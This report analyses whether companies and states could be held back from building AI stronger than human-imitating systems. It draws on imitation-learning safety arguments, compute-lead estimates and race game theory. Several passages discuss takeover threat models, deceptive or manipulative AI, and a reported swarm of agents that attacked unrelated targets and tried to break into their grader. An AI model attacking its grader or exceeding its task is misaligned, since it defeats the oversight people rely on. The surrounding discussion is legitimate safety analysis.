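# Coordination needed to hold back stronger AI while human-level imitators are still in use

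## Human-level imitators and why restraint on stronger AI comes up

A human-level imitator is an artificial intelligence (AI) trained to predict and reproduce what people would do, with abilities that stay near those of the people it copies. Some AI safety researchers think such systems would be fairly safe and could do useful work before anyone builds something stronger. A plan to rely on them fails if someone builds the stronger system in the meantime. Companies and states have reasons to build it, so the plan needs a way to hold them back.

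### Copying people and training for results

In imitation learning, developers collect records of what people did in many situations and train a program to assign high probability to what a person would do in a new one. The training doesn't measure whether the person's action was good. In reinforcement learning, the program acts and receives a number, called the reward, based on how things turned out, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever tended to bring higher rewards. Because the reward depends only on the outcome, the program can become much better at the task than any person, and it can do so by means that no person would use.

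Chess has both superhuman programs and programs that imitate human players. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained the same neural-network framework on games between people from the website Lichess. They trained it to predict the move a human would play instead of the move that should be played, and they dropped the search through possible continuations that strong engines rely on. The resulting program, Maia, has nine versions, one for each band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each version predicted best for players near its own band.

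Weakening a strong engine does not produce a human imitator. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, with 15 different limits on how far ahead it could search. The stronger settings predicted human moves better than the weaker ones for players of almost every level, even though the strong settings play far better chess than those players. So a program can have roughly human strength without playing like a human. The safety argument below depends on likeness to people, not on a modest level of skill.

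*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one network design for both purposes. Trained on human games, its largest Maia-3 model predicted the move the player actually made in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions, compared with the previous best of 55.9%. No predictor could come close to 100%, because people often choose different moves in the same position. Trained on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself, the same design added more than 100 points to Leela's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. For comparison, the engine Stockfish gained about 46 points from 14 months of development between two versions. Leela, with the new design, later beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine cup.

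The stronger network also learned by prediction. Monroe and colleagues trained it to predict the moves that Leela's search had chosen, and its strength came from the earlier rounds of self-play, where winning was the standard. Learning by prediction therefore makes a program an imitator in the relevant sense only if the program is predicting people.

With that in mind, the terms are as follows:

- A **human-level imitator** is an AI trained to predict and reproduce what people would do, with abilities near those of the people imitated.
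- An **optimization-trained system** is an AI trained, for instance by reinforcement learning, to achieve results rather than to copy people.
- A **successor** is an AI more capable than the human-level imitators in use. It would usually be optimization-trained, though a program that learned by copying a stronger AI, as Leela's new network did, would count too.
- **Restraint** is any arrangement that keeps developers from building successors while imitators remain in use. It could be a promise, a law, a treaty, a limit on hardware or a threat.

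### Why an imitator might be safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) starts from the observation that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and adds that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore depart from human behavior in two ways, and it would be easy to tell apart from any person. But training is aimed entirely at making an imitator indistinguishable from a person, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. Cohen and Hutter do not offer this as a proof, but they think it leaves anyone who predicts extinction from an imitator with the burden of carefully defending each step of how that would happen.

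Their first premise is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever had the means to take over the world. That nobody has done so is therefore poor evidence about what a person, or a faithful copy of one, would do with vastly more power. Many people have gone as far as their means allowed. The second premise partly makes up for this weakness, since even a would-be tyrant seldom wants everyone dead, including family and friends. Together, the premises give a fairly good argument that imitators would not cause extinction, but a weaker one that they would not seek domination. The argument is strongest when the imitator's power is close to that of an ordinary person, which explains the stress on "human-level".

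*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2022) gives a mathematical version. Its imitator starts out knowing nothing and sometimes hands the decision back to the human demonstrator to learn what that person would do. These requests rapidly become rarer. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the main theorem gives an upper bound on its probability when the imitator acts instead. When the event is a catastrophe, this bound is a kind of safety guarantee, but only relative to the demonstrator. The theorem offers no protection where the person would have had a fair chance of doing something terrible.

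Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger with several co-authors have all described ways an advanced imitator might become dangerous, although Christiano and Branwen consider their own scenarios possible rather than likely. In most of these scenarios, a goal-directed part forms inside the network and takes over its output. Cohen and Hutter respond to each scenario and find it implausible, though they hedge somewhat where their answer depends on how future networks are built.

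### What the argument leaves out

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right and imitators are harmless, their safety argument applies only to imitators and doesn't stop anyone from training other kinds of systems. If a careful developer runs only imitators while a rival with similar hardware trains a system to achieve results rather than to imitate people, everyone, including the careful developer, faces whatever danger the rival's system carries. The careful developer's choice does nothing to reduce that danger.

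Even the chess example shows the temptation to train something other than an imitator. Maia is the choice for a lifelike sparring partner, but someone who wants to win will pick Leela.

Cohen and Hutter themselves conclude that it will be necessary to restrict the spread of reinforcement-learning agents and similar systems that plan over the long term. Unlike imitators, these systems are "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". In earlier work with Michael Osborne, the two had identified plausible conditions under which running a sufficiently competent agent of this kind would make human extinction likely. They also ask regulators to go easier on imitators, so that heavy rules on the safer algorithms do not stall the effort.

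Cohen (2019) had raised the issue years earlier in *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Cohen imagined a group of people in a house with a computer, responding at the keyboard to the images, videos and audio files it shows them. A learning algorithm models how the group responds, and after enough rounds the developers freeze the model and put it to work. Such imitators could run much faster than human thought, and in very large numbers. Cohen asked whether enough of them could "prevent unfriendly AGI from being made". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, and it is "unfriendly" if it is hostile or indifferent to human interests.

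This use is more ambitious than office work, since the imitators would be helping to police the world. It also somewhat weakens the safety argument, because a very large number of fast copies acting together would have a kind of power that no person has ever had.

Cohen added a remark which matters more for the present subject than the question did. Even if the scheme would work, he wrote, there would still be the challenge of "convincing all serious AGI labs" that running a superhuman AGI is unconscionably dangerous and that "we should stick to imitating humans". He called the challenge "neither trivial nor hopeless". The hard word in it is "all", because a single capable laboratory that stays unconvinced is enough to spoil the plan. Nor can the imitators solve this problem on their own behalf at the start, since until they exist in numbers any restraint has to come from people. (In the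 replies, Wei Dai doubted that good enough imitators would arrive before dangerous AI did.)

### The position in December 2026

No leading AI model today is a pure imitator, but all of them have something like one inside. Developers first train a network to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Then they train it for results. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all current cutting-edge language models in this way: as reinforcement-learning agents tied to a "base policy" that is purely predictive. The tie is a penalty for drifting away from the predictor. In its usual form, training seeks the policy π that maximizes

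$E_\pi[R] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$

where *R* is the reward, π₀ is the predictor, $D_{KL}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained system's choices have moved from the predictor's, and β sets the price of moving.

Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty does not reliably carry the imitator's safety over into the finished system. When the predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted person, which spreads probability across the explanations that fit the evidence, the penalty does not dependably constrain an advanced agent. Roughly, such a predictor has to assign some probability to odd behavior in unfamiliar situations, so a strong optimizer can behave oddly there and incur little penalty. Present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes, but when the researchers trained a language model with reinforcement learning, they found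 evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice.

This makes restraint harder than the chess example suggests. Maia and Leela are separate programs, so having one does not give a person the other. But a language model that predicts people well is also the starting point for an optimization-trained system, and anyone who has the model can go on to that next stage of training.

Predictors are improving fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that the varied methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence of a trained predictor. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) includes OpenAI's internal record of how well its base models predict a fixed set of unseen text from the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, which is in effect the predictor's average surprise, so lower is better. Using the figures for 13 models, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated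 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026 on, about seven times as fast.

"Human-level" no longer describes the abilities of the leading models well, because a model can evidently be far beyond nearly everyone in one field and short of the experts in another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal, machine-checkable language. Few people could do either. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, dated ten weeks earlier, put that model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" in AI research and development.

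A world in which the leading developers use only imitators is therefore hypothetical and now rather remote. Reaching it would mean persuading developers to give up a stage of training they already depend on, which is a bigger request than asking them not to start. The coordination problem, however, already exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote as chief executive of Anthropic that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. One of his two reasons was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had been speeding up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. An attack on the grader is the kind of behavior one would fear from training in which only the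 grade counts.

Amodei proposes limiting the rate of progress so that safety work has time to catch up, and says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. The imitator plan needs a stricter limit, a ceiling on capability. A capable developer who ignores either limit can undo it for everybody. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", and Amodei says that parts of his plan need coordination across the industry and then between governments. At OpenAI, Pachocki accepted that publishing the perplexity figures would show competitors where the company stood, but he published them anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

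Three main things could hold developers back. The first is agreement, in the form of company pledges, laws that bind companies, or treaties between states. The second is control of compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI, so that nobody can assemble enough of it for a successor without permission. The third is a careful developer getting so far ahead that it could hold back all the others by itself, which might make a general arrangement unnecessary.

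## How long before a careless developer builds something stronger

Even with no agreement in force, a careful developer with more compute than its rivals can finish training imitators while a careless developer is still working toward something dangerous. The length of this lead determines how much must be achieved through restraint. In the comments to *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen tried to estimate it in a long exchange with Wei Dai.

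### Cohen's argument from computing power

Cohen compared two idealized learners, neither of which could run on a real computer. Solomonoff induction is a predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives the simpler ones more weight. AIXI is an agent that predicts in much the same way and then takes whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward. They stand in for the imitator and the optimization-trained system, and Cohen assumed that practical versions of both would use similar shortcuts. His argument needs three quantities:

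- *h* is the training either learner needs to predict human behavior well. An imitator needs no more than this.
- *h + d* is the training the agent needs before it could take over the world.
- *f* is the careful team's compute divided by that of the best-equipped careless team.

Cohen expected *d* to be much smaller than *h*, because he thought the hard part for both learners was modeling people, especially their politics and strategy.

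Cohen first wrote that the plan's prospects depended on whether *d* really was that small, but he withdrew the claim after Wei Dai asked why. He had been assuming that the careful team also needed *h + d* steps of training, so a large *d* would have delayed it. But the imitators are ready after *h* steps, and only the careless team has to train for another *d* steps, so any *d* above zero is enough for the argument.

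Suppose the careful team needs *T* months to train its imitators, and that training speed is proportional to compute. The careless team then needs

$f \cdot T \cdot \frac{h+d}{h}$

months to reach danger, which is at least *f* times as long. The window between the two dates is at least (*f* − 1)*T*.

As a purely illustrative example, if imitators arrive after 6 months and *f* is 4, danger comes no sooner than 24 months, leaving a window of at least 18 months. Setting *d* to a tenth of *h* moves the danger to 26.4 months, so nearly all of the window comes from the lead in compute. If *f* is 1.5, the guaranteed window is only 3 months. The size of *d* matters when the teams are evenly matched, because *d* then provides the whole window, and a tenth of *h* gives less than three weeks.

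Cohen noticed that the careful team could spend its lead on numbers instead of time. It could train *f* copies of a still-learning imitator side by side, and they would reach human level at about the moment the careless team succeeded. That uses up the whole window. Freezing the imitator once it is good enough works better, since running a trained model takes much less compute than training it. (How many copies it would take to police the world is a separate question.)

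### Whether the dangerous agent might come first

Wei Dai disputed the order of events in Cohen's list, where the agent learns to predict people before it becomes dangerous. Many tasks don't require an accurate model of people, and Wei Dai thought that killing everyone probably doesn't either. An imitator needs an accurate model of people whatever its job is. Developers might therefore have a dangerous agent well before anyone had a usable imitator, and they would be tempted to deploy the agent for the work it did well.

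In Cohen's terms, let *g* be the amount of training at which an agent becomes dangerous, which may be more or less than *h*. The careless team gets there after *fTg/h* months, and the window is negative if *g* is less than *h/f*, which in the example is a quarter of *h*. If *g* were a tenth of *h*, the careless team would have its agent after 2.4 months, 3.6 months before the first imitators. Wei Dai's objection therefore requires that danger take so much less training than imitation that the careful team's lead in compute can't make up the difference, though a small difference is enough if the lead is small.

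Cohen conceded the point for chess, where a program needs no model of people, and partly for driving. Taking over the world seemed different to him, since the agent would have to foresee how people would respond to its moves and work out how to get around their suspicions. He thought both learners would have to model "the smart part of the human", and suggested that this might be the real disagreement.

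Wei Dai granted this for the time being but argued that imitation is less efficient. An imitator must also reproduce useless quirks, such as the way a particular image triggers a memory and influences a decision, while an agent trained for results learns only what helps it. He cited multiplayer video games, where reinforcement-learning agents reached human level before imitators did. Cohen replied that those agents can model the other players with little extra work, by assuming that the others play roughly as they do, and that this shortcut doesn't work in the wider world. He added that an agent planning a takeover must model the world under many possible plans, while an imitator must model only a few people in situations they will actually meet.

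The history of language models supports Cohen's view of the order, since prediction came first and large-scale training for results came later. But this support is weaker than it seems, because Wei Dai's scenario needs only one narrow agent that is very good at something destructive, rather than a broad system.

If dangerous AI can be built before human-level imitators, restraint has to begin before there are any imitators to protect. Cohen suggested that policy specialists could prepare the world to wait for safe algorithms even when dangerous ones were ready to run. Wei Dai thought that billions of people might die during the wait, and that the necessary global coordination would use up a great deal of political capital and carry dangers of its own.

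### Different methods and a changing lead

Cohen's *f* compares amounts of compute, so the argument assumes that both teams make the same progress per unit of compute. If the careless team finds a method that is *m* times as efficient, its effective disadvantage shrinks to *f/m*. If *m* is 3, the 24 months in the example become 8, and the window shrinks from 18 months to 2. If *m* is 4, the window can vanish, apart from the small amount that *d* adds.

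Better methods do sometimes produce sudden gains. OpenAI's o1, which the company announced in September 2024, did far better than its likely predecessor GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the jump to a new stage of "reasoning training" and not to a lot more training compute. Had a careless developer found that method first, a comparison of chips would have given no warning. (Algorithmic efficiency also rises from year to year, which wears away a lead more gradually.)

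Wei Dai asked whether the careful team would also have to solve safety problems that the careless team could ignore. Cohen said it would if imitators turn out to need special measures to stop goal-directed parts from forming inside them. He saw no other safety problem that the careful team would have to solve.

The value of *f* is also likely to change. Cohen proposed that the careful team use some of its compute to earn money and buy more. Wei Dai answered that the careless team could do the same, and probably sooner, because a profitable agent for jobs that don't involve modeling people should take less compute than an accurate imitator. Cohen accepted this. The lead could therefore shrink while the imitators are still in training.

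The value of *f* also depends on who counts as careless. If the second-largest developer stops being cautious, the lead immediately drops to the ratio between the two largest developers, even if nobody has bought more chips.

### Rivals with a predictor of their own

In Cohen's argument, the careless team pays for all of its own training and ends up with a different kind of system. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worry about rivals who have the same kind of system and use it badly. They propose "conditioning" a powerful text predictor, which means giving it text that sets up a situation and letting it predict what comes next. A careful user might set up a situation in which able human researchers write a paper on AI safety. A careless prompt might instead lead the model to predict the output of a hostile AI, which could be as dangerous as output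 from the AI itself.

Hubinger and colleagues expect followers to copy the leader's way of building a predictor, since few companies would spend a fortune on an untried method when a rival has shown that another one works. This would help, because they consider predictors easier to make safe than agents. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to prompts. Training a large model costs a great deal, while trying a new prompt on it costs very little, so nothing keeps a rival from using careless ones. Even on a careful team, someone might ask out of curiosity about their future great-grandchildren, or about stock prices in the year they plan to retire, and get a manipulative answer.

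A rival could also go beyond prompting the predictor and train it to choose actions that lead to futures a predicted human would approve of. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be enough to produce AGI without further research, so they expect powerful predictors to shorten the time left before AGI.

The approach Hubinger and colleagues propose limits how capable a model can be, which gives rivals a motive to build something stronger. A model that only predicts people can do at most what some group of very capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, perhaps five years. Above that limit AI agents are bound to do better, and below it they may be better at dividing a problem into pieces that suit a machine. The researchers hope the limit is high enough for predictors to help make the next, stronger models safe.

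*Conditioning Predictive Models* also identified a weak point that has since become more important. If fine-tuning, the training that follows the prediction stage, turns a predictor into something else, the paper's safety methods no longer apply. The plan would then require developers to stop fine-tuning or substantially change how they do it.

### The risk of running out of time

A careful developer who expects rivals to be careless has to decide how much risk to take itself. Hubinger and colleagues divide the danger into three parts, following Lucassen and colleagues, in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*:

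- **Timeout risk** is the risk that the careful developer does too little and someone else causes the catastrophe first.
- **Simulation risk** is the risk that the careful developer asks its predictor for too much and receives the output of a manipulative AI.
- **Non-simulation downside risk** is the risk that the careful developer causes the catastrophe in some other way, for instance because the supposed predictor is really a deceptive agent.

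Reducing one of these risks tends to increase another. A developer can lower timeout risk by acting sooner and more drastically, but drastic action can go wrong. It can lower simulation risk by removing training texts that make a hostile AI seem likely, but the model then knows less and is less useful, which raises the other two risks.

Lucassen and colleagues work out the cost of asking for too much. Let *n* be the probability, by the predictor's own lights, that the world it is describing contains no hidden manipulative AI. Let *c* be the probability that the requested event would happen naturally, say that researchers solve the alignment problem within ten years. Assume, pessimistically, that a manipulative AI would always fake the event. The probability that the answer is genuine is then

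$\frac{nc}{nc + 1 - n}$

With *n* at 0.99, a request for a one-in-ten event gets a genuine answer about 91% of the time, and a request for a one-in-a-hundred event gets one only half the time. In this model, a single manipulative answer is fatal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a real AI could not predict exactly what people would ask for, so the true odds are somewhat better.

Even a careful developer might accept odds that bad if the risk of running out of time is high. In another toy case, Lucassen and colleagues suppose that alignment research will take 35 years on average and AGI will take 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two dates are independent, the research finishes first only about 8% of the time. If simulations sped the research up by five years, that chance would rise to 24%. Even if the simulations had a 50% chance of ending in disaster, the overall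 chance of success would be 12%, still better than 8%.

Restraint changes the same calculation by delaying AGI. A five-year delay also raises the chance to 24%, with no simulation risk, and a ten-year delay raises it to 50%. The years are made up, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. Effective restraint gives careful developers less reason to be reckless themselves.

### From o1 to R1

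OpenAI's o1 is the one good historical check on how long developers use a predictor without training it further. Developers already used some reinforcement learning on their language models before o1, mostly to make replies that people would rate highly. With o1, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, September 12, 2024) describes the process as "highly data-efficient". The model placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad.

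DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, announced a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20, just 69 days later, and reported results at the level of OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. The full model, R1, followed in January 2025, about four months after o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares it with the December version of o1:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
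|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, % correct) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, % correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider (code editing, % correct) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

V3 is DeepSeek's ordinary language model, and R1 started from the same pretrained base. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but still scored lower on the other two tests.

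The interval is only a rough measure, because OpenAI had worked on o1 before announcing it and DeepSeek may have started before September. Still, DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI while most leading developers were disclosing little about how they trained reasoning models. Training its base model, V3, took 2,788,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Willison notes in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta had used eleven times as many for Llama 3.1 405B, so a large lead in compute evidently didn't determine who would catch up.

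The added training was cheap. *DeepSeek-R1* puts it at 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at rental prices, which is about 5% of the hours used to train V3. The main runs used 512 chips for less than twelve days in total. These figures leave out earlier experiments on a smaller model and V3 itself, which cost roughly $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites a higher outside estimate of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to train the base model, but even by that estimate most of the compute went into training the base model to predict text.

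DeepSeek then made R1 free to download and build on, and people had downloaded it 10.9 million times by the time *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls R1's training process the de facto reference for this kind of work. DeepSeek also trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own reasoning model. Like Leela's new network, those smaller models learned by copying a system trained by optimization.

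This step would be hard to recognize from a model's tone, because developers can make a system trained by optimization sound like a person. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, whose reasoning often mixed languages and was hard to read. Human annotators rewrote some of that reasoning in a natural, conversational style, and a language model produced more examples in that style. DeepSeek then trained R1 on the results before R1's own reinforcement learning, so R1 says "I" more often than R1-Zero did. The researchers warn that the style mostly reflects their own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

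The 18-month window depends on whether the careless team has to train its own predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that the added training needed to reach danger is 5% of the training needed for prediction, the same ratio as R1's added training to V3's training. With a quarter of the careful team's compute, a careless team that trains its own predictor still needs about 25 months. If it has a copy of the careful team's predictor, it skips *h*, has only *d* left to do, and needs about five weeks.

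R1 was nowhere near able to take over the world, so the real *d* could be much larger. Reinforcement learning has also grown, with OpenAI reportedly using ten times as much compute on reasoning training for o3 as for o1. If a dangerous model took ten times R1's share, the team with the copy would need a year. That is a more comfortable margin, but it lasts only while nobody takes the step, and the careful company is best placed to take it. With its own predictor and all of its own compute, that company would need three months at ten times R1's share, or about nine days at R1's share.

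## Why companies and states would break a restraint that protects them

A company can believe that stronger AI endangers everyone, including itself, and still have a reason to build it. If it expects a rival to go ahead anyway, holding back leaves most of the danger in place and lets the rival collect the rewards. This reasoning isn't always sound. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when it is.

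### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modeled a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
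- *s* is the care a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- µ is the importance of capability. When µ is low, the teams differ little in skill and a bit of carelessness can decide the race.
- *e* is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. With *e* at 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

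Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so that all of them choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its care by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and the team gives up *e* when that success belongs to somebody else. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and it would now win with a less safe AI, which costs it ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

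$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$

(If this exceeds 1, every team takes full care.) The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity. Only the product of the two matters here, so halving the enmity lowers the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but it still has to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. If the leader takes care *s* and has a lead of Δ, the runner-up would have to cut its own care to *s* − Δ to draw level. It gains by this only if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, its payoff from letting the leader win. The runner-up therefore has no reason to try as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. In Cohen's argument a lead gave the leader time, but here it sets how much care the leader can take. That limit is proportional to the lead, so it is close to zero when two teams are evenly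 matched.

With µ set to 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is higher when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams also raises the risk in the table, but it can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race.

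The result about knowledge is awkward for restraint, because parties to an agreement have to look into each other's work. But the harmful knowledge in the model is about how strong a rival is. An inspector could report that a company is keeping to a limit without revealing how good its methods are. (When OpenAI published its perplexity record, it told its rivals exactly the sort of thing that raises the risk in this model.)

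Teams in the model can choose how carefully to race but can't stay out, so the model doesn't cover a promise not to build at all.

### A promise between two parties

Suppose that two parties have promised not to build a successor while they use imitators. The following numbers are invented, and they measure how good each outcome is for one of the parties:

- 70 if both hold back
- 100 if it builds alone and nothing goes wrong
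- 20 if it holds back, the other builds, and nothing goes wrong
- 60 if both build and nothing goes wrong, since each then has an even chance of getting 100 or 20
- 0 for a disaster, which strikes both parties and has probability *p* as soon as anyone builds

If the other side holds back, building is worth 100(1 − *p*). Holding back is at least as good when

$p \geq 1 - \frac{70}{100} = 30\%$

With *p* at 10%, building alone is worth 90 and breaking the promise pays. With *p* at 50%, it is worth only 50. The full payoffs for one party are:

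| Its own choice | *p* = 10%, rival holds back | *p* = 10%, rival builds | *p* = 50%, rival holds back | *p* = 50%, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 70 | 18 | 70 | 10 |
| Build | 90 | 54 | 50 | 30 |

At 10% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Building is better whatever the rival does, so both build and get 54 each, although both could have had 70 by holding back. At 50% it is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each party does best by matching the other, so neither has a reason to break the promise if both are holding back, or to stop alone if both are building.

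Even when *p* is above the 30% threshold, a party should hold back only if it trusts its rival enough to do the same. If *p* is 50%, it needs to be at least 50% sure that the rival will hold back. At 40% it needs to be 71% sure, and at 31% it needs to be 97% sure.

Below the threshold, the chance of being caught can deter a party that fear of disaster doesn't. Suppose a defector caught in time ends up with 40, after anything from lost trade to sabotage of its data center. With *p* at 10% and a detection chance of *d*, breaking the promise is worth 40*d* + 90(1 − *d*). This falls to 70, the value of keeping the promise, when *d* is 40%, so any higher chance of detection makes breaking it the worse choice. A party that sees no danger in successors needs a detection chance of 50%, and one that puts the danger at 20% needs only 25%. But once the rival is building, a party does better by building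 too, even if caught, than by holding back (40 against 18). Inspection therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of mutual assurance, where both sides can still end up racing.

The parties act on their own estimates of *p*, which may differ. Suppose one puts it at 50% and the other at 10%. The optimist builds whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist knows this, compares 30 with 10, and builds as well. If the pessimist is right about the danger, both get 30 instead of 70, and the pessimist has helped bring about the danger it recognized. Making the pessimist more alarmed would not change this outcome, so restraint depends on persuading or monitoring the optimist.

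### Prisoner's dilemma or mutual assurance

People who want their country to race usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this a central tenet of their view and disputes it, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already objected to treating AI development as an arms race. In Grace's model of an ordinary arms race, each side owns ten units, building weapons costs one, and the better-armed side takes everything the other has, so building is always the better choice. Grace then adds a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if either side builds. Building alone now brings an expected loss of 1, building when the other side also builds brings a loss of 6, and not building when the other side does brings a loss of 10. Each side therefore wants to do what the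 other does. Building is always the better choice only while the chance of destruction is below 45%, and above 90% neither side should build even if the other does. These thresholds depend on the payoffs, which Grace made up. In this report's earlier example, the prisoner's dilemma ends at 30%, and there is no second threshold, because a side whose rival builds does better by building too unless disaster is certain.

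Grace also tried a model in which one side's safety work partly protects the other. The rival puts everything into speed. An unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Full investment in safety cuts a player's chance of being first from 50% to zero, but half of the safety work carries over to the rival. The best choice is still to put everything into safety, because making the rival halfway safe is worth more than the lost chance of winning. This depends heavily on the rival using the work. If the rival ignores it, the cautious player has lost the race without making the rival any safer. Grace claims little for the model beyond showing that the right speed is sensitive to many plausible assumptions.

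Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, includes extinction in the payoffs of a race between two countries in a March 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the country expects its rival to rush, it should rush too, because that lowers the risk by ten points and leaves it in charge if all goes well. If it expects its rival to wait, rushing would add 40 points of extinction risk. Waiting is then better as long as the country values a world shared with the rival at more than about 56% of a world it leads, counting extinction as zero.

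Carlsmith finds this more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, but he doesn't think real players will necessarily behave as the game prescribes. An actor who considers the danger imaginary will rush whatever the others do, and may not even want everyone to slow down. That is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would sign an agreement if they could trust it. Expectations also matter a great deal when there are two stable outcomes. A government that keeps saying its rival is bound to cheat gives that rival good reason to expect the government itself to cheat.

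The incentive to build also depends on whether a second builder adds to the danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyzes a game about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces the next, stronger AI. When the risk is high and the two builders' risks add up, building is a mistake for each player whatever the other does. At the same level of risk, the game becomes a stag hunt if one builder already creates all the danger. The real situation is probably somewhere in between. The example with 70 and 100 assumed a shared danger. If each project could go wrong independently, the chance of getting through both would be (1 − *p*)², and holding back would be the better choice even against a builder once *p* passed 67%.

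### When the prize itself is dangerous

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from what advocates of racing believe, which is that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that if so, the winner faces three dangers:

- **War.** Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centers or chip factories before it finished.
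- **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in ability, and control is hardest to keep during a fast jump. A system able to beat the great powers' armies could also beat its owner's.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system could overpower the institutions of their own country, including the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

The dangers come one after another, so moderate odds add up. In the example above, if there were three independent dangers, each as bad as a disaster and each with a 12% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 32%, which is above the threshold.

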